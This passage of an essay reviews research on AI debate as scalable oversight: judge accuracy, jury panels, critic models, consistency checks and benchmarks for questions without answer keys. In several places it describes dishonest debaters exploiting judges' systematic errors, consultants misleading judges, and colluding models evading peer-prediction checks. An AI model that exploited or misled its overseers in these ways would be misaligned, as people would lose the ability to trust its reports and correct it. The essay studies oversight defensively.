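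To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers then instructed some AI judges to hold a false general belief and others a true one. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 answer in line with its assigned belief more often. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief from 4% to 20%. The researchers told judges to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if they met strong reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

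Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold. That would explain why people, who knew little about the topics, gained more than the models. If this is right, debate would help less on conceptual questions when judges already have beliefs about them. The hospital board would benefit from hearing that the other hospital's trial excludes patients over seventy, but its members may have held their views about future generations for years.

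### Whether a jury is safer than one judge

A debater in training can learn to exploit a judge's systematic mistakes, and with a single judge it has only one set of mistakes to learn. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that such mistakes could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce this risk.

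The standard argument for juries depends on each judge being right more than half the time and on the judges' errors being independent. If each of seven judges is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 71% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is right 60% of the time, the same as a single judge. If each judge is right only 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 29% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. An experimenter with an answer key can find out which of these cases applies, but on a conceptual question, a unanimous vote by seven judges could occur in any of them.

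In their human experiments, Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts by vote, giving more weight to confident judges. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result of any method they tried. Groups of two to four people, with a coordinator, also discussed their verdicts for up to ten minutes, but this did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

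The researchers also assembled panels of three or seven AI judges. The majority held the true general belief in some panels and the false one in others. The judges read a debate, gave their verdicts and then discussed them. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others contained models from different companies that were given different personal backgrounds. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answers during the discussion.

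| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Among copies of one model, judges who were right changed their answers more often than judges who were wrong, even though they had reported slightly more confidence. Either the false position was easier to argue for, or the models held the false beliefs more firmly. In mixed panels, judges who were wrong changed their answers more often, though only the result for panels of seven was unlikely to be due to chance. Those panels' accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion.

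Requiring the judges to agree did the most harm. In panels of three copies of the same model, where most judges started with the true belief, the panel was right 92.6% of the time before discussion and 81.9% after it. An overseer who wants several AI judges would do better to collect their votes separately, or at least not to require consensus.

It is less clear what makes a panel diverse enough for a moral question. Different models make different factual mistakes, some of which cancel out, but the models learn from much the same writing and may have absorbed the same moral assumptions. A panel of people could include both utilitarians and their opponents, but a majority vote would then mostly reflect how many of each the overseer invited.

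These panels also faced an easier test than the one Voudouris and colleagues have in mind, because the debaters argued for statements that the researchers had written in advance. A debater trained to win would look for the claims the jury was most likely to get wrong, and jurors who are reliable on average may still get a few of the same claims wrong.

### A critic who knows better than the judge

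Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal have studied debates in which the judge can see the whole problem. Results from an early round were not very encouraging. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako highlighted one positive result, that picking the best of four speeches helped debate in particular on a set of logic puzzles.

Later results were better. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports on eight combinations of task and models, including mathematics problems added in June. A stronger model proposes a solution. A copy of that model, acting as critic, agrees or disagrees and gives its reasons. Both then write rebuttals, and a weaker model from the same company judges whether the solution is correct.

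Macro-F1, the measure used to score the judges, averages how well a judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones. If a proposer is right 61% of the time, a judge that approves everything is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

| Task and models (debater / judge) | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
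| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Code, Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code, gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code, Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

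Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions, because the critic gave the judge concrete objections, such as an input on which a program would fail. But the comparison with consultancy again overstates the benefit of debate. With gpt-oss on mathematics, debate scored 0.75 and consultancy 0.68, yet the judge also scored 0.75 after reading the solution alone. Consultancy scored lower because the consultant's explanations persuaded the judge to accept wrong answers.

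Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study of debates about short stories, objected in the comments that macro-F1 might favour debate unfairly. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who approves solutions at random scores 0.5 by approving half of them but only about 0.4 by approving 90%. Consultancy makes judges approve more, so it could score lower for that reason alone. Elasky and colleagues therefore recalculated the results with Youden's J, the share of correct solutions a judge approves minus the share of wrong ones, which is zero for any judge who guesses. The five gains remained. They ranged from 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in ordinary accuracy.

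#### Checking the critic or copying it

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge can check the critic's claims. The weakest judges summarised the critic's argument instead of checking it, and made basic arithmetic mistakes when they did check.

Even a judge who benefited from debate may have done little more than copy the critic. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong about hard questions, which are also harder for the judge. But Elasky and colleagues think much of the benefit probably comes from judges simply agreeing with a critic who knows more than they do.

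Copying a critic helps when the critic is right more often than the judge. A judge who is right 70% of the time alone gains ten percentage points by copying a critic who is right 80% of the time, and loses ten by copying one who is right 60% of the time. The experimenters could measure the critic's accuracy because they had the answers. Nobody can measure how often a model is right about whether future lives count equally, so the hospital board couldn't tell whether copying the critic would help or hurt.

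Michael also objected that this isn't really adversarial debate, because the critic may agree with the proposer, and that oversight methods need testing against an opponent who is trying to mislead. Elasky and colleagues accept that description and plan to train models in both cooperative and adversarial versions. In the cooperative version, debaters who agree would earn nothing if they were right and lose points if they were wrong. The penalty is meant to stop them from agreeing on a false answer, but applying it requires knowing the correct answer.

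Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that rewarding debaters for persuading the judge may conflict with informing the judge. They propose that the AIs work together to resolve their disagreement instead of only opposing each other. But on a conceptual question, two AIs might resolve a disagreement by settling on an assumption they share, and the judge would have no independent sign that they were wrong.

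#### Why replies added so little

In the table, a single critique helped as much as a full debate with rebuttals. Arnesen and colleagues had also found that judges did about as well after one round as after two. This makes some sense for mathematics and code. Once the critic names an input that breaks a program, the judge can work through it, and the proposer's reply doesn't change what the program does.

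Philosophical objections are less often decisive. In the earlier debate about the surgeon, Alice answered Bob's first argument, and he needed a second, about a secret killing, to defeat her answer. A judge who stopped after one critique would have missed this exchange, which shows how strong the objection is. Replies may therefore matter more on conceptual questions, but no experiment with an answer key can confirm that they do.

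Replies might also matter more once debaters face pressure to win. *debate with self play best of n optimization* describes a test on ten coding questions, in which a proposer wrote up to twenty solutions and submitted the one that did best with the judge. Without a critic, the proposer won more often but with less accurate solutions. Adding a critic removed this effect, and a round of rebuttals raised accuracy further. With only ten questions, the gains in accuracy were not statistically significant.

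In most of these experiments, debaters can write whatever they like within a word limit. The protocols with mathematical guarantees instead require them to break an answer into small claims and argue about one of them, so results from one format are only weak evidence about the other. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the free-form format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

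### What a judge of conceptual questions would lack

In the experiments where debate worked best, judges could usually check something, such as a quotation from the story, a cited journal article or an input that crashed a program. The nearest equivalent in philosophy is a counterexample. The board can check the debaters' reasoning by confirming that a principle really does imply that a surgeon may kill one patient to save five, but it can't look up whether the killing would be wrong. Even in mathematics, checking isn't always easy. In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues noted that a judge sometimes had to derive the answer independently, which is much harder than confirming an error that someone has pointed out.

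Judges of conceptual questions would also lack feedback. Michael and colleagues concluded from the mistakes in their experiment that training judges better could make debate more accurate. The obvious way to train a judge is to reveal the right answer after each verdict. The judge can then learn, for example, that a debater who ignores a direct question is usually hiding something. The only feedback available to the hospital board is other people's opinions. Expert ratings of arguments are probably the best such feedback. A few hundred of them noticeably improved a small AI judge, but they teach a judge to agree with the raters.

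An overseer could train judges on factual debates and hope that their skill carries over to questions with no verifiable answer. Some of it should, such as noticing when a debater changes the meaning of a word. But a judge who has learned from hundreds of factual debates to trust the side with more citations may mistakenly favour whichever moral theory has the larger literature.

A critic known to be more accurate than the judge is the hardest thing to replace. An overseer could choose the model with the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, but that score mostly measures agreement with a few experts about the quality of arguments. A model might agree closely with those experts and still be no better than the board at deciding how much a death in twenty years matters. If the critic then disagreed with the proposer, the board would have to use its own moral judgement to decide which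 to believe, even though the debate was supposed to make up for the weaknesses of that judgement.

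## How to test debate without an answer key

An overseer who can't measure a judge's accuracy can still check for signs that a debate procedure is going wrong. For example, the judge may contradict itself or give a confident verdict when the arguments don't settle the question. Before trusting a procedure that passes these checks, the overseer should ask whether a procedure whose verdicts didn't depend on the truth could also pass them.

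### Looking for contradictions

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a way to find mistakes without knowing the correct answers. Suppose a forecaster gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so at least one forecast must be wrong, although nobody can tell which.

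Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, for contradictions. Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns doesn't change who is winning, yet it changed the program's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of 200,000 positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling, so finding none is weak evidence of consistency unless the search was thorough.

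ACCoRD, which makes up 20% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, looks for contradictions on conceptual questions. Cooper and colleagues ask one copy of a model for the probability of a claim A, and another copy for the probability that A and a second claim B are both true. The answers must satisfy

P(A) ≥ P(A and B),

because A is true whenever both are. A model that gives "GPT-5 is conscious" a 20% chance and "GPT-5 is conscious and can suffer" a 30% chance has contradicted itself. Other items ask models to rank options instead of giving probabilities.

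ACCoRD contains nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, which AI models wrote and an automated system checked. The researchers then checked and approved 567 of them themselves, and only those count towards the index, where a score of 100 means perfect consistency. In August 2026 the best models were still well below 100, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain when models would get close. They consider a model's inconsistency on a set of questions a good indication that people shouldn't trust its reasoning on those questions by default.

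However, a high score doesn't show that a model's beliefs are true. Two judges can be perfectly consistent even though at least one of them is badly wrong. For example, a judge who is certain that only living things can be conscious will give both claims about GPT-5 a probability of 0, while one who is certain that anything able to describe its own states is conscious and can suffer will give both a probability of 1.

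#### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

Consistency might still be a useful clue if consistent models also tended to be accurate. Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using forecasts of events whose outcomes they knew. They measured each contradiction by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning, a gambler can sell the forecaster two bets that each pay £1, one on winning for 50p and one on not winning for 60p. The gambler collects £1.10 and pays out only £1, because only one of the bets can win. The researchers counted contradictions at least this large as failures. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed this check on more than half of the questions.

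Some kinds of contradiction predicted inaccurate forecasts much better than others. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between contradictions and forecasting error was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the check in the candidate example, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

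They also adjusted a model's forecasts to remove certain contradictions. This made the model more consistent on the checks they had targeted, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy. A forecaster who answered 50% to everything would pass seven of the ten checks. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that larger language models are not always more consistent than smaller ones, but warns against concluding that the larger models reason worse.

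An overseer can test a debate procedure for consistency by holding separate debates on related claims, each before a judge who hasn't seen the others. If one judge ends up 70% confident that a hospital board should fund research, and another ends up 70% confident that it should not, the procedure's results are inconsistent. The test is most useful for catching debaters who can persuade a judge of whatever they are defending. It won't catch judges who apply the same false principle every time.

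### Accepting an answer that nobody can refute

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compare AI models on problems too hard for people to mark. It counts an answer as correct if no adversary has convincingly shown it is wrong, and calls this critique-resilient correctness.

One model writes a question and answers it. If any other model can refute the answer or show that the question is badly defined, the researchers drop the question. Otherwise the other models answer it, and the model that wrote it looks for errors in their answers. It has to identify a specific fault, such as an invalid step in a proof, or show that the answer leaves out something a reader would need in order to check it. A panel of AI judges votes on the criticism, and if the vote isn't unanimous, people decide.

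Marro and colleagues tried this on 352 mathematics questions with eight models. The models' scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with their results on three existing mathematics tests, which have answer keys. People spent only about 90 hours settling disputes. When the researchers replaced them with AI models, even one as weak as GPT-3.5, the rankings barely changed.

The method assumes that a wrong answer contains a specific error that the adversary can find and has a reason to report. It also assumes that the adjudicator never upholds a mistaken criticism and can settle disputes in the time available. If the adjudicator meets these conditions, a successful refutation shows that the answer is wrong. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that an answer's survival shows only that it withstood these particular critics.

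Some wrong answers went unrefuted in their own results. A stronger model judged that 160 of 3,779 pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question (4.2%) contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those 160 pairs was wrong. The rate was 14–18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models.

An overseer could measure the same thing on conceptual questions by having critics attack both answers and counting how often both survive. The figure would probably be far higher than 4.2%, since opposing views in ethics have survived centuries of criticism. Critics could also get many questions rejected by pointing out that a word like "conscious" has no agreed definition. Marro and colleagues warn against using the method where errors can't be pinned down, and leave open whether it would work for ethics or policy.

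Even if only one answer survived, it might rest on a mistaken assumption that all the critics share.

### Measuring what a procedure rewards

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. They imagine a judge who believes whatever an AI says. Such a judge would be over 90% accurate with Claude on these problems, but would believe a dishonest AI just as readily.

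They propose measuring how much more an AI gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Their agent score difference is

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after an AI has argued for that one. The two can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29, so the AI does better by arguing for the true answer. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0.

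In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the judge hears both sides at once, so p(false) is 1 − p(true) and the measure contains the same information as the judge's confidence in the true answer. The measure differs from judge accuracy mainly when the judge hears only one side.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several procedures on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Their version of the score is twice the gap between the two probabilities, so it runs from −2 to 2.

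| Procedure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone, rewarding agreement with its own view | 1.24 |
| One argument, with no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate rewarded honesty most, but only slightly more than the judge's unaided opinion did. Consultancy did worst, apparently because questioning the consultant gave it more chances to mislead the judge. The researchers describe the experiment as a small demonstration.

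Researchers can measure both probabilities without an answer key, but they need the key to know which one is p(true). Suppose the hospital board gives treatment a probability of 0.8 after Alice argues for it, and gives research a probability of 0.6 after Bob argues for it. The score is +0.29 if treatment is the right choice and −0.29 if research is. The board can therefore tell how strongly the procedure favours treatment, but not whether treatment is the right choice.

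The test also needs an AI that argues for the false answer as skillfully as a truly dishonest AI would. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instruct a model to do this, and acknowledge that the results depend on how realistically it follows the instruction.

Ratings of argument quality could replace the labels "true" and "false". On a conceptual question, an overseer could use experts' ratings to measure how much more the judge rewards a debater for a good argument than for a poor one. However, a debate procedure could then score well because it has the same biases as the experts.

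Peer prediction is a way to reward honesty without labels. It scores a model's answer by how much that answer helps predict other models' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that this penalises a model that deceives on its own, but the proof doesn't cover models that collude. Models with the same bias could also score well without colluding, since each one's false answer would help predict the others'.

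### When a confident verdict is an error

Sometimes the most accurate verdict is that the arguments don't settle the question. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models recognise this. Its No-Consensus Benchmark combines ten datasets in seven categories, including moral dilemmas, cultural norms, matters of taste and open scientific questions. One question is whether doctors should take bone marrow from a patient to save four others from paralysis if this would paralyse the donor. Where records of people's answers were available, the benchmark generally includes only questions on which no more than 70% of people agreed.

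Five models answered the questions directly, judged pairs of answers, and debated each question before another copy of the same model. They could always give a neutral answer or declare a tie. The models were often neutral when they answered directly but usually took sides in the other roles. The table shows how much less often two of them were neutral after a debate.

| Type of question | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
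|---|---|---|
| Open scientific questions | 52 points lower | 85 points lower |
| Moral dilemmas | 53 points lower | 57 points lower |
| Matters of taste | 34 points lower | 58 points lower |

One exception was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, which was neutral 49 percentage points more often after debates about ambiguous stories. All five models are now old, so current ones may behave differently.

How often a debate ended in a tie depended almost entirely on the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8–11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62–65%, whichever of the five models were debating. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges tend to keep their initial views. The tie rates alone don't prove this, since a judge could change its view on many questions and still declare the same number of ties. But they suggest that the debate has little effect on how often a judge leaves a question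 undecided.

A confident verdict isn't always an error when people disagree. For example, the benchmark includes the question of whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and a judge can reasonably be confident about that. Radharapu and colleagues accept that some of their choices are open to dispute and that neutrality isn't always the right response.

A judge's confident verdict is an error when neither answer is right for everybody, as with whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. It is also an error when there is a right answer but the arguments don't justify that much confidence. For example, a judge who is 95% sure after a weak debate has made a mistake even if the answer they chose turns out to be correct.

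An overseer can sometimes detect the second error by repeating the debate. Suppose 100 debates on the same question produce 80 verdicts for research and 20 for treatment. If one answer is right, at least 20 of the verdicts must be wrong. A judge whose average confidence was 95% is therefore overconfident, whichever answer is right.

A judge could pass both tests by declaring every question a tie. To prevent this, an overseer should include some questions that a good argument settles, such as whether a premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes is a moral claim.

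### Hiding the answer or waiting for it

The usual alternative is to test debate on questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge doesn't. This measures accuracy directly, but it may not show how debate performs on conceptual questions. Carro and colleagues wanted topics that had verifiable answers and that people already held beliefs about. They point out that these aims conflict, because the subjects people hold the strongest beliefs about, such as divisive political issues, often have no verifiable answer.

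A judge could also pass the test by relying on clues that work only on factual questions, such as which debater cites more journal articles. Experimenters could get closer to the real task by hiding a logical mistake in a philosophical argument. They would then know that the judge should reject that step, even without knowing whether the conclusion is true.

Another option is to record a procedure's verdicts now and score them when the answers are known. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 forecasting questions that will have answers by the end of 2028, and built 3,000 consistency checks from them. Recording verdicts before the answers exist avoids a common worry with questions about the past, which is that a model's training data may contain the answers.

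Waiting for an answer is less useful in philosophy, where few questions are ever settled. Those that are settled may be unusually easy, so success on them would be weak evidence of success on the rest. The overseer would probably also have to treat agreement among experts as the answer, and if the experts had read the AI debates, the debaters might have caused that agreement.

| Test | Needs correct answers? | What failure shows | How a procedure that ignores the truth could pass |
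|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | No | At least one verdict is wrong | It applies one false principle everywhere |
| Surviving criticism | No | The answer is wrong or can't be checked, if the adjudicator is reliable | The critics share its false assumption |
| Agent score difference | Yes, or ratings instead | It rewards falsehoods or poor arguments at least as much as true answers or good ones | With ratings, it shares the raters' biases |
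| Neutrality | No, but needs questions that the arguments leave open | The judge is too confident | It declares every question a tie |
| Hidden answers | Yes | It fails even where people can check | It uses clues that work only for facts |
| Waiting | Eventually | It was wrong on questions that people have since settled | It persuades the experts who settle the question |

### A test for the hospital board

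Suppose an overseer wants to know whether to trust AI debate on one question from the hospital board's decision: does a death in twenty years matter as much as a death today? The overseer tells the debaters to accept the earlier figures of 40 lives saved now by treatment or 60 saved in twenty years by research, so they argue only about how to value those lives. The overseer also sets the pass marks before seeing any results.

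First, the overseer tests whether the judge can spot hidden mistakes. Philosophers write 50 short arguments about the question, some on each side, and a second version of each with one faulty step. One argument correctly says that at a discount rate of 3% a year, 60 deaths twenty years from now count as about 33 deaths today. Its faulty version multiplies 3% by twenty, takes 60% off, and gets 24. The judge has to prefer the sound version in at least 45 of the 50 pairs, including pairs whose conclusion it disagrees with.

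Next come separate debates on four related claims, ten for each. Imagine that the judge's average probabilities are these:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| A death in twenty years matters as much as a death today | 0.70 |
| A death in twenty years does not matter as much as a death today | 0.45 |
| Deaths in twenty years and in a hundred years both matter as much as a death today | 0.60 |
| The board should choose whichever option prevents more deaths, counting each equally | 0.72 |

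The third figure is acceptable because it is lower than the first. The first two add up to 1.15 instead of 1, a larger contradiction than Paleka and colleagues would allow. The fourth doesn't have to match the first, because the board could have other reasons for choosing between the options. An overseer has to check that each constraint follows before counting a violation.

The overseer then repeats the main debate 100 times, swapping the debaters' sides and the speaking order. Half of the judges initially favour equal weight for future deaths, and half oppose it. Suppose equal weight wins 48 of the 50 debates before judges who initially favoured it, but only 24 of the 50 before the others. It has then won 72 of the 100 debates, so if the question has a right answer, at least 28 verdicts are wrong and average confidence above 72% would be too high. The gap between the two groups shows that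 the verdict depends heavily on who is judging.

To test whether the judge rewards merit, the overseer asks people who support discounting future lives and people who oppose it to rate the same arguments without seeing one another's ratings. The overseer keeps only the arguments whose quality the two camps agree on, and pairs a good argument with a poor one for the same answer. If the judge gives that answer a probability of 0.6 after a debate using the good argument and 0.5 after one using the poor argument, the scores differ by log 0.6 − log 0.5, or about 0.18. The overseer then repeats the comparison for the other answer. If good arguments score higher than poor ones only when they support giving future lives equal weight, the judge is probably responding to the conclusion.

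Finally, models from several companies try to refute both answers. If they refute neither, the overseer treats the question as unresolved, even if one answer won more debates.

A procedure could pass all of these tests and still be wrong if the judges, raters and critics all gave too little weight to people who haven't been born. The overseer can make such a shared error less likely by recruiting people from different moral traditions, but can't rule it out.

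The overseer doesn't have to decide how much that risk matters, because the contradictory probabilities and the gap between the two groups of judges are reason enough to keep the verdict out of the training data. The board can still use the arithmetic from the debates, including the finding that the better option changes at a discount rate of about 2% a year.
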